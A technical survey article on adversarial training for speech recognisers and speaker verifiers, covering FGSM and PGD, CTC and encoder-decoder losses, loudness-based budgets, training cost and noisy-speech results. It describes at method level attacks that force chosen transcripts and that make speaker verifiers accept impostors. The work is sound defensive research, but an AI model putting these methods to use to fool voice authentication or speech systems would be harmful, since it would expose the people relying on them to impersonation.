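# Adversarial training for speech recognition and speaker verification

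## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two speech tasks

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm makes small changes to the inputs, chosen to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to speech recognisers, which turn a recording into text, and to speaker verifiers, which decide whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be.

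Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model get them wrong, while a person notices little or nothing. Random noise of the same size usually does far less harm because it doesn't push the model's output in any particular direction.

### Discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample and network they tested. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Many of the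 adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different structure or networks trained on a separate set of images.

The search was too slow to make training on its results practical at scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that led to a much faster method. They argued that neural networks behave much like linear functions over short distances. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. If every input number moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. The change in the output therefore grows with *n*, even though each input number changes by only ε. A second of speech sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 such numbers.

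### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors derived from this argument, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters and *L* the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows, for each number in the input, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every input number by exactly ε, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed.

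With a perturbation budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, a standard network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on the average of the loss on clean digits and the loss on their FGSM versions, recomputing the perturbations as the weights changed. The error on FGSM examples fell to 17.9%. A control network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbation. Adversarial training also reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Some speech researchers later used it for that improvement alone, rather than to defend against attacks.

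A single step is a crude way to maximise a curved function. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and corrects course after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π brings the result back within the budget. When the budget caps the change to each number, Π clips any number that is more than ε from its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. A number after the name gives the step count, so PGD-10 takes ten steps.

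### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches for the worst perturbation δ within the budget. The notation ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no number in the input may change by more than ε. The outer minimisation holds that perturbation fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it. In practice, for each batch of training data, the program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the perturbed batch with the original labels, and updates the weights. The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because the worst perturbation changes as the weights change.

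A small value of this objective would mean that no perturbation within the budget does much damage. Larger perturbations still could, and the assurance within the budget depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem, which no one can solve exactly for a large network. To test how well PGD does, Mądry and his co-authors ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and none reached a much higher one. Based on these experiments, they conjectured, but did not prove, that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do significantly better than PGD.

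In the same study, networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that one step can produce, a failure known as label leaking. They did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so FGSM remains a reasonable choice.

PGD training held up better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues allowed each colour value to shift by up to 8 out of 255 and used seven PGD steps in training. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack is named. Capacity also mattered, as small networks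 trained against PGD sometimes failed to learn the task and assigned every image to one class.

PGD requires a lot of computation because seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update. Researchers have therefore kept looking for faster versions, but these still suffer from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a model abruptly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks partway through training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which a strong fast method collapsed this way in about half its runs. An added safeguard prevented the collapse in all four runs that used it, but a multi-step PGD method still scored higher while using several times as much computation.

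### The best results on images

Image researchers now compare defended models mostly with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two improved versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

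*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of undefended models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, at the same budget of 8/255, scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the most robust model scores 78.80% and 62.12% at half that budget. Both models come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took adversarially trained models and damped small variations in their internal features. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, so adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, presented in 2025) reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a larger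 transformer, long training and tens of millions of synthetic images.

These are large gains over 2017, but the best models still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, and they are less accurate than undefended models on clean images. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5%. On average, the clean accuracy of robust models was lower than that of undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

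### How a speech recogniser works

A speech recogniser takes in a waveform, which is a long list of air-pressure readings. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a system typical of its period. DeepSpeech divides each second of audio, made up of 16,000 readings, into 50 short frames and converts each frame into a handful of numbers that describe its frequency content. A neural network processes the frames in order and, for each one, outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a special "blank" symbol.

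The frames outnumber the letters, and nobody has marked which frame belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a training loss that gets round this. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame, and it reduces to a text when one merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks: "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". The probability of an alignment is the product of its per-frame probabilities, and the probability of a text *p* is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it:

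$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \,\to\, p}\; \prod_i \Pr(\pi_i \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \Pr(p \mid x)$$

After training, a decoder searches for a likely text, often with help from a language model that scores word sequences. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes more recent recognisers, which often replace CTC with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the audio into internal features, and the decoder writes the text piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. In both designs one can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the waveform, which is all that FGSM and PGD require.

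The usual measure of a transcript is word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S*, *D* and *I* count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "turn off the lights" and the recogniser prints "turn on the lights please", there is one substitution and one insertion against four correct words, so the WER is 50%. The WER can exceed 100% if the recogniser prints a long string of wrong words, and this does happen under attack.

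### Speaker verification and speaker identification

A speaker verifier also begins with a waveform and its frequency features, but its network compresses the whole recording into one vector, a speaker embedding. A customer first enrols by recording a few utterances. In the verifier that Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, studied, the system averages the embeddings of those utterances into a stored vector **v**. When someone later claims to be that customer, it computes the embedding **u** of the new recording and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

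$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

A score above a threshold means acceptance.

Speaker identification is easier to test than verification. The system chooses among a fixed set of known speakers, just as an image classifier chooses among known classes, and researchers report plain accuracy. Verification has to work for people who never appeared in the training data. The two tasks are still closely related. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* that developers train most modern verifiers to identify the training speakers, then take the embedding from an inner layer. Even so, robustness in identification does not establish robustness in verification, because an attacker on an identifier needs to make another known speaker score highest, while an attacker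 on a verifier needs to push one similarity score across a threshold.

A verifier can err by accepting an impostor or by rejecting the true speaker. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. A lower EER is better, and random guessing gives 50%. A successful attack can push the EER above 50% by making impostors score higher than genuine speakers.

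### Attackers and the size of a perturbation

A white-box attack uses full access to the model, including its parameters and gradients. It is the hardest test and the most common one in research, since it does not rely on the model staying secret. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another, in the hope that both share the same weakness. Measured accuracy depends heavily on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under white-box PGD-7. It kept 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy without adversarial training.

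An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, treat resistance to attackers who lack this knowledge as the minimum that any defence should meet. When adversarial training is the only defence, it is contained in the model's weights, so a well-run white-box attack already takes it into account. Adaptive attacks matter more for testing purification, which tries to remove the perturbation from a recording before the recording reaches the model. An attacker who computes gradients on the model alone does not adequately test the purifier.

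An attack can also be untargeted, where any error counts as success, or targeted, where it has to make the system output a particular phrase or accept a particular identity.

For audio, researchers often state the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech over the power of the perturbation:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}} \ \text{dB}$$

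A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech. At 30 dB the speech has a thousand times the power of the perturbation, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times. In the experiments of Jati and colleagues, a cap of 0.002 on the change to each waveform reading gave an SNR of about 30 dB. The same cap gives a lower SNR when the speaker is quieter. Carlini and Wagner instead compared the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the speech, which gives negative figures that are not interchangeable with SNRs.

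By 2018 researchers had shown working attacks on both speech tasks. Carlini and Wagner, with full access to the model, made DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as phrases they chose, and succeeded every time. Kreuk and colleagues used FGSM to raise one speaker verifier's false acceptance rate from 4.88% to 94.63%. Listeners could barely tell the altered recordings from the originals, picking correctly 54% of the time when guessing would give 50%.

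### Another method with the same name

In speech papers, "adversarial training" often means domain-adversarial training, which is a different method. A second network is trained to predict the recording condition, such as the microphone or the background noise, from the recogniser's internal features. The recogniser is trained both to transcribe well and to make those predictions fail, which encourages its features to carry less information about the condition. This method doesn't perturb the input, and its aim is to help the recogniser cope with new rooms and microphones.

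The overlap causes confusion. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) trained recognisers on FGSM examples generated afresh for each batch, which image researchers call adversarial training. They called it data augmentation, and used "adversarial training" to mean the domain-adversarial method, which they contrasted with their own.

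## What changes when the training loop is applied to audio

Adversarial training has the same objective for speech as for images. An attack raises the loss, and a weight update lowers it. But the input, the loss and the budget take different forms for speech, which has several consequences even before anyone tests a trained model.

### One training step for a recogniser

A training batch contains recordings *x* and their correct transcripts *y*, with every sample of the waveform between −1 and 1. A typical step runs as follows:

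1. Measure the average power of each recording and set its budget ε.
2. Start the perturbation δ at zero, or at a random point inside the budget.
3. Run the recogniser on *x* + δ, compute the loss against the correct transcript, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the waveform.
4. Move every sample of δ by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip any sample that has gone beyond ±ε.
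5. Repeat 3 and 4 until the attack has taken *K* steps.
6. Hold δ fixed, compute the loss on the clean and the perturbed recordings, and update the weights to reduce a weighted average of the two:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-w)\,L(\theta, x, y) + w\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The mixing weight *w* sets how much the perturbed speech counts in the loss. Setting *w* to 1 gives the original objective of Mądry and colleagues, which uses only perturbed inputs. Jati and colleagues set it to 0.5 for their speaker identifier. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) adds the two losses with equal weight, the same ratio as *w* = 0.5.

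*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a method for protecting recognisers that companies fine-tune from public models, uses a heavier weight. It counts the perturbed loss four times as heavily as the clean one, which amounts to a *w* of 0.8. Raising that ratio from 2 to 6 on Whisper-Medium, a version of OpenAI's public recogniser, increased WER on clean Polish speech from 11.5% to 13.2%. WER under attack was lowest at a ratio of 4, so the heaviest weight reduced accuracy on clean speech without adding resistance.

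Their training attack takes ten steps of ε/4 each. Together they cover 2.5ε, enough to carry a sample from one edge of the budget to the other. The attack also uses momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients as well as the newest one.

Sun and colleagues used a simpler loop in 2018. They updated the weights on a clean batch, computed one FGSM perturbation, and updated the weights again on the perturbed batch. Their labels were also simpler, because an existing recogniser had matched every frame of audio to a speech sound. The loss was therefore an average of ordinary per-frame classification losses, and the training method used for images needed almost no changes.

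Kürzinger and colleagues computed the perturbation from the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording instead of the correct one, which they used only for the weight update. They did this to avoid label leaking, in which a model learns to recognise predictable one-step perturbations.

### Perturbing features or the waveform

Many recognisers begin with a front end, a fixed computation that turns the waveform into frames of frequency features. A training program can add the perturbation before or after this computation. Adding it afterwards is easier because the features form an array much like a small grey-scale image, so code written for images works on it directly. Sun and colleagues perturbed features, as did Kürzinger and colleagues.

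A perturbed array of features may not match any playable sound. Neighbouring frames usually overlap and share waveform samples, so a change to one frame can be inconsistent with the next. The front end also discards information, such as the phase of each frequency. Kürzinger and colleagues note that, because of this loss, one can't turn the perturbed features back into audio.

The budget doesn't carry over either. Suppose that each feature is the natural logarithm of the energy in a frequency band, and that the perturbation's amplitude in that band is *r* times the amplitude of the speech. The feature can then rise by at most

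$$2\ln(1+r)$$

During loud speech *r* might be 0.03, so the feature can rise by only 0.06. In a pause, where the perturbation might be ten times as strong as the recording, it can rise by 4.8. FGSM on features moves every feature by the same ε, which was 0.3 in one of Sun and colleagues' experiments. The model therefore trains on changes to loud speech that are too large for any quiet sound to cause, and it isn't trained on the large changes that a quiet sound can cause in pauses. Normalising the features changes these numbers but doesn't make the limits equal.

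This matters little if the goal is better recognition in ordinary noise, as it was for Sun and colleagues, because no attacker has to produce the perturbed input. A defence against people who submit altered recordings must be trained on perturbed waveforms.

To perturb the waveform, the program has to pass gradients back through the front end. Carlini and Wagner did this in their attack on DeepSpeech, although earlier researchers had found it difficult. Jati and colleagues wrote their front end as a differentiable module with no trainable parameters and placed it before the network, so that FGSM and PGD changed the waveform directly. Some newer recognisers, including Meta's wav2vec 2.0, process the raw waveform with trainable layers, so they need no separate front end.

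Even a waveform perturbation reaches the model unchanged only when the audio is supplied as a digital file. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone.

### A loss over a whole transcript

An image classifier gives one label per image, and the attack lowers that label's probability. A speech recogniser's loss covers a whole transcript, and its form depends on the architecture.

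CTC adds up the probabilities of all alignments that reduce to the correct text. Let *p*ₜ(*k*) be the probability that the network gives to symbol *k* at frame *t*. Differentiating the CTC loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CTC}}}{\partial \log p_t(k)} = -\gamma_t(k)$$

where γₜ(*k*) is the share of the correct text's total probability that comes from alignments with symbol *k* at frame *t*. The gradient is therefore largest where most correct alignments agree on a symbol. Delaying a letter by one frame usually gains an attacker little, since the delayed version is often a correct alignment too. The attack has to make all the correct alignments unlikely at once.

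An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its loss adds up the errors on the individual tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{l} \log \Pr(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

Each term in the loss is computed as if the decoder had output every earlier token correctly. At inference, the decoder continues from its own output, so one wrong word can cause errors in the words after it. The loss that PGD maximises does not include these further errors, so two perturbations with the same loss can produce very different WERs.

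Kürzinger and colleagues tried to exploit the decoder's dependence on its own output. They suspected that a gradient summed over the whole sentence spreads the perturbation too thinly, so they computed the gradient from a short window of tokens. In one synthetic test sentence, an attack on a three-token window turned "gave christina a present" into "game christian out priasant" and left the following words intact. A version that slid the window along the sentence spread the errors more widely. On another test sentence, the sliding version produced a character error rate (WER counted in letters) of 54.3%, compared with 41.3% for an attack on the CTC loss.

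Their model had both a CTC output and a decoder, so they also averaged the two perturbations. On the same sentence, the average produced an error rate of only 34.8%. Part of the drop may occur because each perturbation moves every feature by +ε or −ε, so wherever the two signs differ, an equal average is zero and leaves that part of the budget unused. These figures come from single sentences, however, so they are weak evidence about which loss is best for training.

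A larger comparison found almost no difference between two losses. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, one using cross-entropy, the token-by-token loss above, and the other using decoding-trajectory adversarial training. Under PGD, their WERs on English were 8.7% and 8.1%, respectively. The test was mild because Liao and colleagues computed the perturbations on the undefended model. A white-box attack might show a larger difference.

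Whisper and CTC models also fail differently under attack. Nafez and colleagues found that Whisper mostly inserts words, because its decoder either repeats itself or writes fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. A CTC model can output at most one symbol per frame, so its errors stay closer to the perturbed audio. Its WER can still exceed 100% if it breaks words into fragments, each of which counts as an insertion. A garbled CTC transcript can therefore have the same WER as a readable but invented Whisper transcript.

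PGD in training is usually untargeted. Nafez and colleagues argue that this also protects against targeted attacks in principle, because if no perturbation within the budget could change the transcript, none could produce a phrase the attacker chose. But adversarial training doesn't guarantee that no such perturbation exists, and they didn't test targeted attacks.

Speaker identification avoids most of these complications because each recording has one label. Verification has a different problem, which is that the attack used in training doesn't match the one the finished system faces. In training, PGD usually alters the audio to raise the speaker-identification loss, while an attacker alters it to change the verifier's similarity score.

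### A budget that follows loudness

Recordings vary in length and loudness, so one limit on the change to each value does not suit them all. Such a limit works for images because they come in a fixed size and range of colour values.

Nafez and colleagues therefore fix the SNR and work out ε for each recording. If every sample of the perturbation is either +ε or −ε, its average power is ε². The largest ε that keeps the SNR at or above a chosen level is then

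$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{10^{\text{SNR}/10}}} = \text{RMS} \times 10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$$

A recording's root-mean-square (RMS) level is the square root of its average power. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 27 dB gives an ε of about 0.0022, and 22 dB gives about 0.0040.

Nafez and colleagues use 22 dB in training and 27 dB in tests, so the training perturbations are about 1.8 times as large. They argue that training perturbations need not be hard to hear as long as accuracy on clean speech is maintained, and that larger perturbations make up for an attack of only ten steps.

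Other speech researchers state ε on the scale of 16-bit audio, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), Carlini and Wagner capped the change at 100, and two later attacks on recognisers used a cap of 400. *WaveGuard* starts from 500 and describes a change of that size as fairly perceptible. The table converts these limits for speech with an RMS level of 0.05, assuming the perturbation reaches the limit at every sample.

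| Limit on the 16-bit scale | ε on the −1 to 1 scale | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0.0022 | 27 dB |
| 100 | 0.0031 | 24 dB |
| 130 | 0.0040 | 22 dB |
| 400 | 0.0122 | 12 dB |
| 500 | 0.0153 | 10 dB |

Perturbations in these studies can differ in amplitude by a factor of seven. Under each fixed amplitude limit, speech at half the RMS level has an SNR 6 dB lower.

An SNR budget sets ε from the recording's average power, which includes the pauses. Adding silence until a recording is twice as long halves its average power and lowers ε by about 30%, although the speech hasn't changed.

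### What a norm misses about hearing

A limit on perturbation size is meant to approximate what people notice. It does this poorly for audio, allowing some perturbations that people can hear and excluding some that they can't.

Some perturbations inside the budget are audible. PGD tends to push samples towards ±ε throughout the recording, including the pauses, where no speech covers the perturbation. Nafez and colleagues measured the effect on about four hours of Polish recordings at 27 dB. A standard intelligibility score was 0.97 out of 1, so the words remained clear. The recordings scored 3.0 on PESQ, a quality measure designed for telephone lines, whose maximum is about 4.5. They describe the perturbation as a steady hiss that a listener may faintly hear between words.

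Some changes outside the budget are hard to hear. Making a recording 10% louder raises its level by less than 1 dB, which few listeners would notice. But the perturbation is a tenth of the signal, an SNR of 20 dB, which exceeds both the training and the test budget of Nafez and colleagues. Loud sounds can also hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners judged perturbations shaped to exploit this effect to be less distorted than unshaped ones 91% of the time.

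Automatic quality scores are an alternative, but researchers don't know how far to trust them. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) found that the usual measures generally track the amount of distortion, but noted that nobody knew how closely they match human hearing. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compared existing measures with listeners' judgements of perturbed music and concluded that the field needed a measure closer to human perception. That study used ten-second music clips, so the results may differ for speech.

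Norms are least useful for comparing different kinds of attack. Liao and colleagues had to compare attacks that changed individual samples, played short sounds before the speech, or resynthesised the speech with a neural network. They considered it meaningless to match norms across such different changes, so they rejected any attack setting that scored below 2.5 on any of three automatic quality measures and kept the most damaging setting that remained.

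Adversarial training trains the recogniser to resist perturbations within a box around each recording. People can hear some of these perturbations, and the box excludes many changes that they barely notice.

### The worst case as a penalty on the gradient

For a small enough budget, one can work out by hand what adversarial training does to the loss. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the waveform. A first-order approximation treats the loss as a linear function near *x*:

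$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

No δᵢ may exceed ε in size, so no term in the sum can exceed ε|gᵢ|. Every term reaches that limit when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ, which is the FGSM perturbation. Adding up the terms gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The sum of absolute values, ‖*g*‖₁, is the L1 norm of the gradient. Nafez and colleagues derive the same result for other norms. To this approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the waveform.

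The mixing weight fits into the same formula. Substituting the approximation into the training loss gives

$$L_{\text{total}} \approx L(x) + w\,\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

so halving *w* has about the same effect as halving the budget. This holds only while the loss is close to linear.

A ten-second recording at 16 kHz has 160,000 samples. Suppose the gradient's absolute value averages 0.01 per sample and ε is 0.002. The gradient's L1 norm is then 1,600, and the worst perturbation adds 3.2 to the loss. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole transcript, the correct text becomes about 25 times less likely.

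Random noise of the same size changes the loss far less. If each sample moves by +ε or −ε at random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. When every gradient entry has magnitude 0.01, the typical change in the loss is 0.002 × 0.01 × √160,000, or 0.008. The adversarial perturbation has 400 times the effect at the same SNR.

Input size alone doesn't show that speech is unusually vulnerable. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) recounts that researchers have long suspected a link between vulnerability and input size. But the colour images in that study, at 224 by 224 pixels, contain 150,528 numbers, nearly as many as ten seconds of speech. A longer recording also doesn't automatically add more to the loss. Many training programs divide the loss by the number of tokens, which makes the gradient at each sample smaller as the recording gets longer.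 This division doesn't change the PGD perturbation, because it doesn't alter the gradient's signs.

FGSM's linear approximation fails when the loss curves within the perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner found signs of this in DeepSpeech. They moved a recording in the FGSM direction and tracked the CTC loss for a target phrase. At first the loss fell faster than along the path to a working adversarial example, but it soon levelled off and never fell low enough to produce the phrase. They attributed this to the logarithms in the front end and the recurrent network's many repeated steps. FGSM could still cause untargeted errors, though with more distortion than an iterative attack needed.

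Training results also suggest that the loss is not linear across the whole perturbation budget. If it were, FGSM would already find the worst perturbation and further steps would add nothing. With an ε of 0.002, Jati and colleagues' speaker identifier had 0% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack when trained on FGSM examples and 43% when trained with ten-step PGD.

Nafez and colleagues nevertheless rely on the approximation to explain their method. They argue that a budget of 27 dB is small enough, and cite earlier work in which first-order effects accounted for much of the observed vulnerability. They don't measure how curved the loss is in their own recognisers, and their training budget of 22 dB is larger than the one they defend.

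A subtler problem is that the penalty depends only on the slope at the clean recording. Training can lower the penalty by flattening the loss at that point while leaving it steep a short distance away. FGSM then has little effect, but PGD can still reach the steep region.

### What the extra steps cost

The attack takes *K* forward and backward passes, and the weight update takes two more, one on the perturbed batch and one on the clean batch. Training with ten-step PGD therefore takes 12 passes per update, compared with one for ordinary training.

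The real factor should be lower, because an attack pass doesn't compute gradients for the weights. In a typical layer, the forward computation, the gradient for the input and the gradient for the weights each take about the same amount of work. Counting each as one unit, a full pass takes three units and an attack pass takes two. Ten attack passes and two full passes therefore take 26 units, about 8.7 times the computation of ordinary training.

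Nafez and colleagues measured the actual times on about 30 hours of Polish speech, using a single RTX 4090 graphics card and ten-step PGD:

| Model | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium | Hours per epoch | 0.42 | 2.91 | 6.9 |
| Whisper-Medium | Peak memory | 17.2 GB | 18.9 GB | 1.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | Hours per epoch | 0.14 | 1.00 | 7.1 |
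| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | Peak memory | 18.1 GB | 18.4 GB | 1.0 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The measured ratios of about seven are somewhat below the estimate, probably because loading the audio and updating the weights take the same time in standard and adversarial training. Memory use hardly grows, because the program can discard each attack step's intermediate results before starting the next.

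Adversarial training of Whisper-Medium for the four epochs that Nafez and colleagues use takes about 12 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. That is practical for a small dataset, but if the time grows in proportion to the data, one epoch on 1,000 hours of speech would take about four days on the same card instead of 14 hours.

The computation required also limits how strong the training attack can be. Jati and colleagues could not run more than ten PGD steps in training, although they tested their models with 100. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for up to 5,000 steps and took about an hour for a single recording, or a few minutes each when they processed ten at once. Training against this attack would mean running it on every recording in every epoch.

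### Cheaper schemes

Speech researchers have mostly saved time by using FGSM or by perturbing less of the data. Kürzinger and colleagues did both. They trained normally for five epochs, then for another five added an FGSM version of each batch with 5% probability. Over the whole run, this added perturbed copies of about one batch in forty, so training took only slightly longer.

Image researchers have tried to keep the strength of PGD training while using less computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) computed the gradients for both the weights and the input in one backward pass. They trained on the same batch several times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation together on each pass. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, this method was nearly as robust as PGD training, needed little more computation than ordinary training, and ran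 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods.

Short fine-tuning runs leave less room for this saving. With the compute of four ordinary epochs, a run that uses each batch four times in a row could go through the data only once. The recogniser would then be trained on each recording in four consecutive updates.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a related method that runs the full network less often. Because the perturbation enters the network only through its first layer, the method computes the gradient at that layer's output once and reuses it for several small changes to the input.

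*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) starts each epoch from the perturbations saved in the previous one, so that a few steps per epoch accumulate into a stronger attack. For speech, this would require storing a perturbation as long as each recording. Thirty hours of audio at 16 kHz contain about 1.7 billion samples, or 3.5 GB at 16 bits each, so storage would not be an obstacle for a dataset of that size.

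The simplest proposal keeps FGSM but starts from a random point inside the perturbation budget. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reported that this small change made FGSM training about as effective as PGD training on images, with each epoch taking as much computation as two ordinary ones. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a version with a single step of length 1.25ε.

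The random start works less well with larger budgets. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) doubled the usual image budget to 16/255 and attacked the trained models with 50-step PGD. Accuracy was 22.24% after random-start FGSM training and 30.65% after ten-step PGD training. According to the paper, the random start helps because it shortens the final perturbation on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances.

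That explanation is a reason for caution with speech, because Carlini and Wagner found that the approximation broke down early there. Plain FGSM training has been tried on speech, but no one appears to have published a test of random starts, reused gradients or saved perturbations in training a recogniser or a speaker model.

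## Tests on ordinary noisy speech, with no attacker

Adversarial training makes a recogniser's loss less sensitive to small changes in its training recordings. Background noise and unfamiliar microphones also change recordings, so the same training might reduce errors on ordinary noisy speech. Sun and colleagues tried this in 2018, measuring word error rate (WER) on noisy speech, but they did not test the trained models against attacks.

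### FGSM training on Aurora-4 and CHiME-4

The acoustic model was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across its whole input. It took 11 frames of frequency features at a time and assigned them to one of about 2,000 classes of speech sound. A decoder then combined these classifications with a language model to produce text.

The main test used Aurora-4, a set of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* read aloud, with noise added afterwards. The training set has 7,138 utterances recorded with two microphones. Some are clean, and others contain one of six types of noise at an SNR of 10 to 20 dB. The baseline model was trained on all of them, so any gain from FGSM was beyond what ordinary training with noise achieved.

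Sun and colleagues tried several perturbation budgets (ε) on separate development data and chose 0.3. The table gives WER in percent on the four parts of the Aurora-4 test set.

| Test speech | Baseline | FGSM | Teacher-student | Teacher-student + FGSM | Teacher-student + random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21 | 3.51 | 2.86 | 3.08 | 3.62 |
| Noise | 6.08 | 5.84 | 5.49 | 5.42 | 5.69 |
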